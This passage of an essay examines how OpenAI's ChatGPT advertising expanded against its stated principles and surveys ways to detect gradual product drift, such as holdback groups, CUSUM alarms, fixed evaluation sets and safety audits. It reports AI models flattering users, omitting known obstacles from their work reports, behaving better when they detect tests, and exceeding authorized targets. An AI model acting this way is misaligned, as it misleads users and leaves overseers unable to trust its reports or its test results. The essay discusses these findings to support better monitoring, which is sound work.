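This is a good defence of changing a product in small steps, but it depends on people noticing mistakes, and the company in the forty-release example could not. Lindblom also relied on interest groups to speak up when a policy neglected them. Advertisers can object through their account managers or move their budgets, but a chatbot's users are scattered and may not know that anything has changed. Lindblom also conceded that officials may miss an excellent policy because none of their earlier steps led toward it.

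### Three tests

Three questions help to separate these explanations:

- **Openness:** did someone entitled to change the purpose do so openly?
- **Whole change:** would the same people have approved the entire change if someone had proposed it at once?
- **Original purpose:** does the product still do what the organization first said it was for?

| Explanation | Openly decided? | Whole change approved? | Original purpose met? |
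|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental displacement | No | Probably not | No |
| Leaders changed the goal knowingly but quietly | No | Yes | No |
| The purpose never governed | No | There was no change to approve | No, and it never was |
| Goal succession | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Hindsight | There was no change of purpose | There was no change to approve | Usually yes |

The whole-change test is the hardest to apply because it concerns something that never happened. Asking the managers now helps little, since they may have grown used to the result. Early plans, revenue forecasts and rejected proposals are better evidence. Even a clear "no" would not prove that the change was bad, because the managers may have learned something along the way, as Lindblom expected. A company can also openly choose a purpose that is bad for its users, so passing the first two tests rules out drift but does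 not justify the result.

### Advertising in ChatGPT, from last resort to 89 countries

In May 2024 Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard University that he found combining ads with AI uniquely unsettling and saw ads as a last resort. In June 2025 he said on OpenAI's podcast that he was not totally against them. That December he paused all work on advertising in a "code red" memo, according to PPC Land, but about six weeks later, on 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads.

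The announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), appeared under the name of Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products. It set out five principles:

1. Advertising supports OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
2. Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
3. Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
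4. Users can turn off personalization, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
5. OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience before revenue.

The test began in the United States on 9 February. On 26 March OpenAI announced that it would extend the ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) justified the extension by reporting "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and few dismissals. This was Lindblom's method, a small trial followed by a slightly larger one. But OpenAI gave no figures, and people who dislike an ad may ignore it rather than dismiss it.

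Growth was much faster after that. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 more countries in August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 on 21 October. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83, but its own September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89.

The product changed as well. By May, American advertisers could also reach people who were not logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. The first ads had a headline, a short text, an image and a link. Digiday later described buttons such as "shop now" and a shopping format with prices and reviews. At the end of October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that the ad card was wider and that all advertisers could use ads with several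 images. The table compares the first test with the situation at the end of October.

| | First US test | End of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 1 | 89 |
| Audience | Logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans | Free and Go users, plus logged-out users in the US |
| Format | One simple ad below the answer | Several formats, including rows of products and a US test of ads during image generation |
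| After a click | The advertiser's website | In a test, a chat with an AI agent that the business sponsors |
| Choice of ad | Topic of the chat, past chats and earlier reactions to ads | Also lists of people that advertisers upload |
| Buyers | A small group, with a minimum commitment of $200,000 | More than 100,000 advertisers so far, many buying for themselves |

### Was the change open, and would OpenAI have approved all of it?

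OpenAI largely passes the openness test. It announced its plans before the first ad appeared, and its managers were entitled to decide how the company makes money. In February it wrote that it would add formats, objectives and ways of buying ads. At its first Cannes advertising festival, the company said "we are clearly in the advertising business now," according to AdExchanger.

OpenAI was less open with users about the details. In August, it mentioned "custom audiences" in an announcement written mainly for marketers. In October, Cox wrote in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026) that most users probably don't know what this involves. Advertisers can upload email addresses, phone numbers or phone identifiers, and OpenAI matches them to ChatGPT accounts.

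The result of the whole-change test depends on the starting date. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue that year and $100 billion by 2030. One small ad under some answers in one country could not earn nearly that much, so the managers who set these goals would almost certainly have approved the October version in advance. Measured from May 2024, the change is a reversal, and Altman might well have rejected it then. But calling ads a last resort had left them open as an option, and he changed his position in public.

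The growth was also predictable without hindsight. On 10 February, the day after the test began, Battelle (2026) compared the harmless-looking ads with early ads on Google and Facebook in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* and predicted an "increasingly sophisticated" platform. The forecast was correct but not very risky, since OpenAI had announced much the same plan.

Most of the changes gave advertisers more reach or more tools, but some decisions limited advertising. From the start, people on the Free plan could turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. According to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), OpenAI needs users' consent in Europe before using their past chats for ads. Without that consent, it can still use the current chat, location, time of day and device type.

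### Hitzig's prediction and the original principles

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the test began and explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* (2026). She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first version to follow the principles. She feared that later versions would not, because the ad business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She pointed to Facebook, which had promised its users control over their data and a vote on its policies. Unlike Battelle, she predicted a change that OpenAI had promised not to make.

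By the end of October, there was no clear public evidence that OpenAI had broken any of the five principles. It still labelled the ads and sold ad-free plans, but some of the changes came close to the limits set by the principles.

One of these is targeting, where OpenAI had promised in February "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting." Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), a summary of Cox's findings, quotes the company as saying that advertisers can target a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users, and that they cannot see who those users are. That minimum is about 0.002 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a small group but much larger than a single person.

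The privacy principle also covers only what advertisers learn about users. Advertisers now use tracking code on their websites and other links to tell OpenAI what people do after seeing an ad, including what they buy. OpenAI can therefore learn much more about its users without breaking its promise.

Sponsored agents are harder to reconcile with the promise that ads do not influence answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of them in September. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes such an agent as recommending products and collecting the details of possible customers. OpenAI can reply that the user chose to click and that the agent is separate from ChatGPT. It had also said in January that people might soon be able to ask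 an ad questions. Still, a user who has just had neutral advice about mattresses may not fully adjust to talking with a mattress seller in the same app.

The rule on sensitive topics has a similar limit. In the first test, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. In October it said its safeguards help keep ads out of sensitive or "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes the same announcement, which presents WeightWatchers as a successful advertiser. This does not break the rule, which covers conversation topics rather than types of advertiser, and the ads may have appeared beside recipes. But a chat about dinner could turn into one about the user's weight.

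The fifth principle has become less prominent. The "Long-term value" section of the February post was about helping people discover products, and it left out the January statements about time spent and about putting trust before revenue. The August announcements also omit them, although each of these posts refers back to the principles and OpenAI has not withdrawn any principle. This may be only a change of emphasis, but those two statements conflict most directly with a revenue target. The promise about time spent also never covered the number of daily users, for which OpenAI already had a target.

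The most important promise, that ads do not influence answers, is the hardest for outsiders to check. Engineers could break it without inserting products into answers. If they trained a new model partly on signals that rise when people shop, its answers might suggest buying something slightly more often. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that the company's measures of trust, relevance and experience have remained strong. It does not say whether the company compares people who have seen ads since February with people who have seen none, or only with last month's users.

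Hitzig's prediction had therefore not come true within its first nine months, but the pressure she described had grown. At the end of August, the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Even if they had earned at that rate since launch, OpenAI would have taken in only about $0.56 billion. It would have needed to earn at a rate of nearly $6 billion a year over the remaining four months to reach its $2.5 billion goal. A team that far behind its target has a strong reason to propose more ads and more prominent ones.

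### Free access and Anthropic's refusal

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for free access. Running the free service is expensive, and without another source of income the company would have to limit it more or charge for it. Free access helps people who cannot afford a subscription, and they can still avoid ads by accepting a lower message limit.

The argument supports only enough advertising to cover the cost of the free service. Income beyond that would pay for something else, such as research, new data centres or profit. Advertising income of $1 billion a year is about $1 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, although the ads were running in only some countries. With today's 1.2 billion users, $100 billion a year would be about $83 each. OpenAI's announcements do not give the cost of serving a free user, so outsiders cannot tell how much income would cover it.

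A few days before OpenAI's ad test began, Anthropic wrote in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot Claude would carry no advertising, not even labelled ads beside the answers. It argued that ads give a company a reason to keep people talking, and that advertising tends to expand once a company builds it into its revenue targets. Refusing all ads is like the self-torturer's safest choice, which is to leave the dial at zero. Anthropic also said it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind.

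Anthropic promoted the decision in commercials during the Super Bowl. According to AIChief, Altman called the company "dishonest" and said that it sold an expensive product to "rich people." His point about cost is fair, because a company without ads has to use money from paying customers to cover its free users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making ads look bad. Refusing ads does not remove every incentive to increase use, since people tend to cancel subscriptions they rarely use.

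## Monitoring that compares the product with a fixed starting point

OpenAI's statement that users' trust has stayed strong since it put ads into ChatGPT would be much stronger evidence if the company had compared people who see ads against a randomly chosen group who have never seen them.

That random group would be a fixed baseline, a standard of comparison that stays the same while the product changes. A company can also use a record of the product's figures at launch, or a set of questions that engineers ask every new version. Each baseline detects different losses, and each stops working if the company updates it along with the product.

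### Holdback groups

A holdback group is a set of users who stay on an old version of a product. It usually contains 1 to 5 percent of users, according to *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?*, a guide from Spotify's software-testing business. A company periodically compares this group with its other users on measures such as satisfaction or return visits. The difference shows the combined effect of all the changes, including any harm that no single change causes alone.

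In the forty-release example, comparing the product with a fixed starting point detects the loss much faster than adding up the results of separate tests. Each release makes users worse off by 0.005 standard deviations (SD), and a test with 10,000 users per group has a standard error of 0.0141 SD. For an 80 percent chance that the measured loss exceeds the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true loss must be about 2.8 standard errors, because the measured loss is more than 0.84 standard errors below the true loss 20 percent of the time.

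2.8 × 0.0141 = 0.0396 SD

With a holdback group, the company makes one comparison after n releases. The loss has grown to 0.005n, but the standard error is still 0.0141:

0.005n ≥ 0.0396, so n ≥ 7.9

The company therefore needs 8 releases. If it adds up n separate test results instead, the total loss is the same, but every test contributes its own random error. The standard error of a sum of independent results grows with the square root of their number:

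0.005n ≥ 0.0396 × √n, so √n ≥ 7.9 and n ≥ 62.7

That takes 63 releases, and by then the typical user does only as well as a user at the 38th percentile did at launch. After 8 releases, the typical user is still at the 48th percentile of launch users.

Even 63 releases is optimistic, because it assumes the company counts every result, including those of blocked releases. Most companies add up only the results of what they shipped, which introduces a bias called the winner's curse. Goetz-Weiss and Cai's *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments* gives the example of a change that truly improves a metric by 5 percent but must show at least 6 percent to ship, so it ships only if luck inflates the measured result. In the forty-release example, the same filter hides about a third of the loss, so detecting the loss from shipped results alone would take about 130 releases.

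| Method | Releases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|
| Holdback group compared with all other users (several million) | 6 |
| Holdback group compared with 10,000 other users | 8 |
| Sum of all the separate tests | 63 |
| Sum of the tests of shipped releases only | about 130 |

The loss takes longer to detect in a smaller product. With 100,000 users and a 1 percent holdback, the holdback group has 1,000 people and detection takes 18 releases. In *Holdouts*, Martini (2023) advises companies to skip holdbacks if they can spare only 1 percent of users and are not as large as Facebook.

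Spotify's guide also warns that a team contaminates the comparison if it forgets to exclude the holdback group from a new feature, and that a change to a system both groups share can do the same. Holdbacks also raise a question of fairness, because people in the group go without improvements. Most companies therefore limit how long a holdback lasts and regularly replace the people in it. If the replacements start from the current version, the comparison no longer measures any earlier losses.

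Some companies have kept a holdback group for years. Facebook kept one to measure the combined effect of its many experiments. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how researchers later came across it and used it for a nine-year study of how ads affect users' welfare. Researchers can therefore use a holdback group to study questions that nobody had in mind when the company set it up.

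### Etsy's quarterly test

The online marketplace Etsy uses a shorter version. According to Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments*, the company keeps 8 percent of its traffic out of all experiments for a quarter while its teams test changes on the rest and adopt the ones they like. At the end of the quarter, Etsy gives a random half of the held-out users all the adopted changes at once and compares the two halves for several weeks.

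If the AI company in the example did this with 10,000 users in each half and ten releases a quarter, it would detect the quarter's loss of 0.05 SD about 94 percent of the time. With only four releases a quarter, the loss would be smaller and the company would detect it 29 percent of the time. Because the next quarter starts from the current product, the company would unknowingly accept most of these smaller losses. If it added up the results from four quarters, or 16 releases, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the total loss. The sum would include four random errors, rather than the sixteen it would include if the company added up a separate result for each release.

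Etsy exempts some changes from the test because its engineers can't always keep two versions of the underlying code working for three months. It also finds the results noisy. Teams often adopt changes that show little or no effect in their own tests, if they don't hurt the main metrics and the team has some other reason to like them. This policy is sensible for a single change, but many small losses could go undetected under it, so the combined test is most important for these changes.

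Etsy and Spotify both cite interactions between changes as a reason to test them together. Martini, who wrote for a company that sells experimentation software, thinks this worry is usually overblown and cites evidence from Microsoft that unexpected interactions are rare and tiny. Martini attributes most of the gap between the sum of the tests and the combined result to other causes, such as the winner's curse and effects that fade as the novelty wears off. Martini considers a holdback that shows 80 percent of the summed gains a cause for celebration, while 20 percent suggests a problem with how the company runs its tests. Occasionally a holdback shows that a series of apparent successes did harm.

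Goetz-Weiss and Cai describe an alternative that their employer, Datadog, sells. It uses the spread of results across many past experiments to shrink each result toward a realistic size, then adds up the adjusted results, so no users have to stay on the old version. The method assumes that the changes don't interact and that the typical effect of a change stays the same over the period. The second assumption fails in the worked example of Goodhart's law, where later candidates differ less in quality.

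### Trends, sums and alarms

A company that can't keep an old version running can at least keep its old figures. Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?* starts from the case of fifty releases that each make an app 5 milliseconds slower. Each one passes its own check, and together they add a quarter of a second. A longitudinal guardrail is a guardrail metric that the company follows across many releases. Spotify describes three ways to do this:

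- **Trend monitoring** follows the metric itself over months, whatever experiments are running.
- **Cumulative estimation** adds up the measured effects of all shipped changes.
- **Threshold alerts** warn the responsible teams when the metric's rolling average crosses a set limit.

A trend captures every influence on users but doesn't separate them. If the crash rate rises by 0.3 percentage points in six months, the releases may have caused it, or more users may have older phones. Adding up test results avoids this problem because every test had its own random control group, but the errors add up too. Spotify gives the example of forty changes that each appear to add 2 milliseconds. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 milliseconds, the total of 80 milliseconds has a standard error of about 32, so the increase is probably real even though no single result was statistically significant.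 When the trend and the sum agree, the evidence is much stronger than either alone.

A threshold alert works only if somebody has decided on the threshold and leaves it alone. A company that looks at a running total after every release also gives chance many opportunities to cross the line. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this problem in 1954, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM. After each release, the company updates a running total S:

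S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the loss measured for release t, in standard errors, with gains counted as negative. Subtracting the allowance k at each release keeps random noise from building up, and the total S never falls below zero. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

The usual choice for k is half the loss the company wants to detect. A loss of 0.005 SD is 0.35 standard errors, so k is about 0.18. Suppose the first four releases show measured losses of 1.2, −0.5, −0.9 and 0.8 standard errors. S then moves to 1.02, 0.34, 0 and 0.62. With h set at 8, a product that isn't getting worse would set off a false alarm about once in 340 releases. One that loses 0.005 SD per release would set off an alarm after about 36 releases on average.

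CUSUM detects a decline far more slowly than a holdback group does, because it still relies on the separate tests and their errors. It works better than a plain sum when a product improves before it declines. If forty releases each add 0.005 SD and later ones each take away as much, the plain sum stays positive until the eightieth release. CUSUM stays near zero while the product improves, so it begins to register the decline soon after it starts.

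The alarm is slow to detect losses per release that are smaller than the allowance, k, which here is 0.0025 SD. If each release made the product worse for users by 0.002 SD, the alarm would take about 105 releases on average to go off, and by then the product would have lost 0.21 SD. A company can lower k to catch these losses, but it must then accept more false alarms or set a higher limit.

### Google's experiments with the number of ads

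The methods so far measure the total effect of many changes, but a single change can also have an effect that takes months to appear. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes an example from Google's search ads, where people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads in general, an effect called ads blindness. A short A/B test of showing more ads misses this effect because it counts the immediate extra clicks and ends before users learn to ignore the ads.

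Even in a long test, it is hard to separate the immediate effect of showing more ads from the effect of what users learn over time. The group that sees more ads sees a different page from the control group every day, and the size of that difference changes with the seasons and other updates. Google ran the test for about three months and then showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in how readily they clicked had to come from what they had learned.

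That gives no answer until the end, so the researchers added another comparison. Each day they showed the changed ads to a fresh random set of ordinary users, for that day only. These users saw the same ads as the long-term group but had no history with them, so the difference between the two groups showed the learning as it happened. The researchers plotted ten changes to the ad system this way, and in each case users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level.

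Hohnhold and colleagues report that the results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years, and that this was good for both users and the business. A short test would have supported the opposite decision. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 6 percent in the first week, but over the next few months users become 8 percent less willing to click. Clicks end up at 1.06 × 0.92 = 0.975 times their original level, a loss of 2.5 percent.

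*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traces users' learning to the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. This let Google predict the long-term effect of a change from figures it could collect quickly. The predictions rest on few cases because each case took about three months to produce. The effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

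This is strong evidence that a longer comparison can reverse a decision, although it comes from Google's own advertising staff, whose summary gives no revenue figures. The longer comparison worked because people who were tired of bad ads stopped clicking on them, so the same number eventually reflected both the users' interests and the company's. But people who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may keep coming back for years, and a long test of return visits would then favour flattery just as a short one does.

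### Microsoft's warnings about long tests

Long experiments can also mislead. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, support measuring long-term value. They give the example of a search engine whose worse results make people search more at first and leave later. But they warn that the result of a long test may come more from its flaws than from any real difference between the versions. The four flaws they name are unstable cookies, survivorship bias, selection bias, and apparent trends that aren't real.

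A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognize a browser. If one user in ten deletes it each month, the company can recognize only 28 percent of the original group after a year. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains that the people who keep their cookies become less and less typical of all users. A chatbot mostly avoids this problem if its users log in, but not if it is open to logged-out visitors.

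Survivorship bias is more dangerous for an AI product because it can make harm look like a gain. Suppose that half the users score 60 on a measure of how well the chatbot solves their problems and half score 40, so the average is 50. A new version lowers everyone's score by 2 points, and 40 percent of the low scorers leave. The average among those who stay is 50.5. The company can avoid this mistake by following up with everyone it assigned to each version, including people who have left, though those who have left are the hardest to reach.

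### The same questions for every version

Engineers can also give every version of a model the same fixed set of questions or tasks and compare the answers. This needs no users and can reveal a change in a specific behaviour. Suppose a company has 1,000 prompts in which users show the model their plans, and the launch version flatters them in 10 percent of its answers. If each release adds half a percentage point, a comparison with the previous version will rarely detect the increase. After eight releases the rate is 14 percent, and the difference from launch is nearly three standard errors.

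SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a real example. SecureBio, an outside organization that tests models for biological risks, had tested earlier OpenAI models with a set of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. It received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and used the same set. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, one variant rarely refused the requests, although earlier models had refused them under the same conditions. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings within four days, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

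The product had refused throughout with the filters on, so a test of the finished product would have detected nothing. Testing the model alone can also mislead. Ariel and Laban gave their 18 models no standing instructions, and a company's own instructions might correct or worsen what they found. A company needs to test both the model and the finished product.

The people or programs that grade the answers also have to stay the same, or the company has to check what difference a new grader makes. Ariel and Laban compared graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two outside raters reached 0.79 with each other when scoring how badly an answer had displaced the user's goal, but their average reached only 0.49 with the average of two AI judges. If a company replaced its raters with an AI judge halfway through a series, the model could suddenly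 seem to change. The company can check for this cheaply by keeping the launch version's answers, mixing them with the new ones, and having its current graders score both without knowing which is which.

Few published studies compare many versions of a product, and the most striking ones are small. AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026) summarizes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Jamie Twiss gave nine versions of ChatGPT and Claude the same debugging task. The program referred to a column of data that didn't exist, so no change to the code could give a correct result. GPT-4 handled this well in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, but GPT-5 produced plausible, wrong code every time. The article suggests that developers trained the newer models on whether users accepted their code, which would be another case of a model learning from approval. The difference is too large to be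 chance, but the test covered only one task, and GPT-5 may well have been better at many others.

OpenAI's reports contain the beginnings of a longer series. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, lists tests of forbidden content, invented facts, health and deception, among others. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated deception tests from its original GPT-5 report and added others. It also estimated that 99.9534 percent of the model's outputs would not break its harassment policy, which means about 470 in a million would. It based that estimate on the kinds of conversations people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking. This makes the test realistic, but if the sample changes with every release, the result can change because people use the product differently. A company could report two figures for each model, one from recent conversations and one from a fixed sample.

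### What the GPT-6.2 Astra report can show

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the main findings. The new model did about as well on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

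The finding about obstacles shows that such a comparison can reveal a failure that an overall score could easily hide. A user who asks an agent to update a set of accounts, for example, needs to be told if a file was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives this problem its own section, "Blocker Deception." OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that new instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce it.

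But "about as well" has the same weakness as "not noticeably worse," and outsiders can't correct for it by adding up the published comparisons, because those measure different things. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often.

| New model | Compared with | Reported change |
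|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 | More likely to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Less likely to violate security and safety restrictions |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit obstacles |

These results suggest a setback followed by an improvement, but they do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra respects users' intentions better than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI could find out by running its current tests on GPT-5.5.

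Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a sign of decline, because tests tend to become more misleading as models improve. The finding about test awareness gives this some support. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases, both in tests and in real use. A new one misbehaves in 12 percent of real cases but recognizes half of its tests and behaves well in those. Its measured rate is 6 percent, so it seems to have improved even though it misbehaves more often in real use. Transformer, a publication about AI, raised the same concern about GPT-6 Astra. Test awareness doesn't prove that a model behaves worse in real use, but it means that a fixed set of tests may no longer measure the same thing in each version. Samples of real conversations are harder for a model to recognize as a test.

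### Keeping an old model for comparison

A website can usually keep an old page design running for a few months at little cost, but an old AI model needs its own computing power, staff who still understand it, and fixes when someone finds a new way to attack it. Martini also points out that when models depend on fresh data, an old version gets worse simply because its data are out of date, which makes the new one look better than it is. Chatbot users, for example, might prefer the latest model because it knows this year's tax rules, and their approval could hide that it has become less candid.

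The old model may also be less safe. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI could have learned a lot by keeping a random group of users on GPT-4o, which had scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy. But those people would not have chosen the more flattering model, and some might have been vulnerable to it. It would be even harder to justify withholding an update that helps a chatbot respond to people in distress. A company can give safety fixes to everyone and hold back only the other changes, but then the baseline is no longer quite the launch version.

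Advertising is one of the few chatbot changes that a company can safely withhold from some users for years. OpenAI's ads earn about $1 a year for each weekly user, so leaving a million weekly users without ads would cost it about $1 million a year, or several times that in its most profitable markets. OpenAI would also have to keep adding randomly chosen new users to the group, or the group would come to represent only ChatGPT's early users.

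These comparisons can only reveal changes in quantities that someone measures. In April 2025, a holdback group without a test for sycophancy would have made OpenAI's GPT-4o update look even better, because it would have shown more return visits with the new version. An old model is still useful when a test is missing, because the company can apply a new test to it later. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The company could make this comparison because it still had the older model. Storing a model costs far less than serving it to users, so a developer can keep every version it has released and test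 them later to find out when a problem began.

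## Monitoring by staff, outsiders and regulators

Storing old models helps only once somebody suspects a problem and writes a test for it. Some purposes also have no good measure. A company may want its chatbot to give people honest advice about their lives, but neither return visits nor a flattery score fully captures that, so people have to look at the product and judge it.

| Who looks | At what | How often | Power to stop a change |
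|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | The next version | Before each major release | Only if the company gives them a veto |
| Employees who object | Whatever they see at work | When they notice something | None, though managers may listen |
| Purpose reviewers | The whole product | At set dates, such as once a year | Depends on who appoints them |
| Observers of ordinary work | How staff carry out their checks | Every few years | None |
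| Journalists | Leaked documents and interviews | Usually after harm | None |
| Courts | Documents they order a company to produce | After somebody sues | They can order a company to stop or pay |
| Outside researchers | The product's answers | Irregularly | None |
| Policy trackers | Published rules and promises | Continuously | None |

### Testers who can block a launch

OpenAI's managers overruled testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The company later promised to let such doubts block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them.

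Outsiders can't easily tell whether the promise has worked, because companies don't normally disclose blocked launches. A company could fix this by publishing how many launches its testers have delayed, without describing the models.

If managers blocked every release that testers objected to, they would lose many harmless ones. Suppose a company plans 40 releases, 2 of which would seriously harm the product, and its testers object to 80 percent of harmful releases and 20 percent of harmless ones. On average, they would object to 1.6 harmful releases and 7.6 harmless ones, so about five in six objections would be mistaken.

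A less demanding rule is that an objection delays the launch until somebody has tested the tester's specific concern. In April 2025, engineers could have written a few hundred prompts that invite flattery and compared the new model's answers with the old one's. Managers could still overrule a tester, but they would need evidence about that concern rather than good scores in an unrelated area such as mathematics.

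Testers can also get used to a product they work with every day, so their standards may shift as it changes. To correct for this, a company can ask them to compare the candidate version with the launch version without telling them which is which.

### Protected dissent

An engineer or a salesperson may notice that a target is pulling the product away from its purpose long before testers judge a finished candidate. The course notes *Rasmussen and practical drift* list barriers to professional disagreement, such as dismissing a critic as "not a team player," among the causes of drift.

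Suppose five employees each have a 40 percent chance of noticing a problem. If half of those who notice would speak up, managers have a 67 percent chance of hearing about it. If nine in ten would speak up, the chance rises to 89 percent. These figures assume that the five notice problems independently, but close colleagues often miss the same problems. Protecting dissent doesn't help with a change that everyone has come to accept.

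Former employees need protection too. Much of what the public knows about GPT-4o's flattery comes from current and former employees who spoke to reporters. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI soon dropped the requirement.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would not normally protect an employee who reports that a tutoring app no longer helps students learn.

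### Reviewing the whole product

A purpose review checks whether the whole product still does what the company first said it was for. Launch reviewers rarely check this because they see only one change at a time. *Rasmussen and practical drift* also identifies the lack of periodic reassessment as a cause of drift, though it discusses drift in working procedures, not in a product's purpose.

Texas has reviewed its state agencies in a similar way since 1977. Under the Texas Sunset Act, most agencies expire on a set date, typically after 12 years, unless the legislature renews them. A commission first examines what problem each agency was meant to solve and how far the agency has solved it. The legislature renews most agencies but has abolished or merged dozens. The number of closures doesn't show whether the commission found the agencies that had drifted furthest from their purpose.

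A company could also set an expiry date for a chatbot, but twelve years would be far too long. Once a year, reviewers from outside the product team would compare the launch announcement with a complete list of later changes and a random sample of recent conversations. If the product no longer served its announced purpose, the company would have to undo some of the changes or announce a new purpose.

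Such a review could also reveal a change that no employee had made. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and which had not been one of its main concerns. Launch reviews were unlikely to consider this shift because no single release had caused it. Yet it made flattery much more dangerous, because a chatbot does more harm by flattering a user's plan to leave a marriage than by flattering their poem.

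The main weakness is the choice of reviewers. Managers who set the usage targets are poor judges of whether those targets have replaced the purpose, and they may pick the vaguest available document as the standard. A board committee or an outside panel would be more independent but know less about the product.

### How airlines observe ordinary flights

Airlines can use a line operations safety audit (LOSA) to find out whether crews still follow procedures when nothing goes wrong. A trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights and records how the crew handles threats and errors. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration, existing records did not adequately show whether crews followed standard procedures, so Delta Air Lines and researchers at the University of Texas began developing these observations in 1994.

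*Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes the first audit in the present form, which took place at Continental Airlines in 1996. The airline used the findings to set targets for improvement. According to the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), the programme is voluntary. An airline needs no approval for its audit and doesn't have to share the results with the regulator.

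The audits depend on crews behaving normally while somebody watches. The Flight Safety Foundation lists the rules that make this more likely:

- Crews can refuse an observer.
- The data are anonymous and confidential, and nobody faces punishment for what an observer records.
- Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together.
- The airline reports the results back to its pilots.

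The observers are often colleagues. The FAA explains that employees being watched by a peer may change their behaviour at first but soon return to normal.

By 2013, the LOSA Collaborative, which runs many of these audits, had collected more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. Its chief executive, James Klinect, said crews often broke procedures intentionally. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that crews who did so were two to three times more likely to make unintentional errors or mismanage threats.

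This partly answers Dekker's warning that departures from procedure may be as common before good outcomes as before accidents. LOSA observers record departures on ordinary flights, before anyone knows how the flight will end, so hindsight can't influence which ones they notice. But the finding is a correlation. Careless crews may break rules and also make more mistakes, or a difficult flight may cause both. Forcing every crew to follow every procedure might prevent fewer errors than one would expect from the figures.

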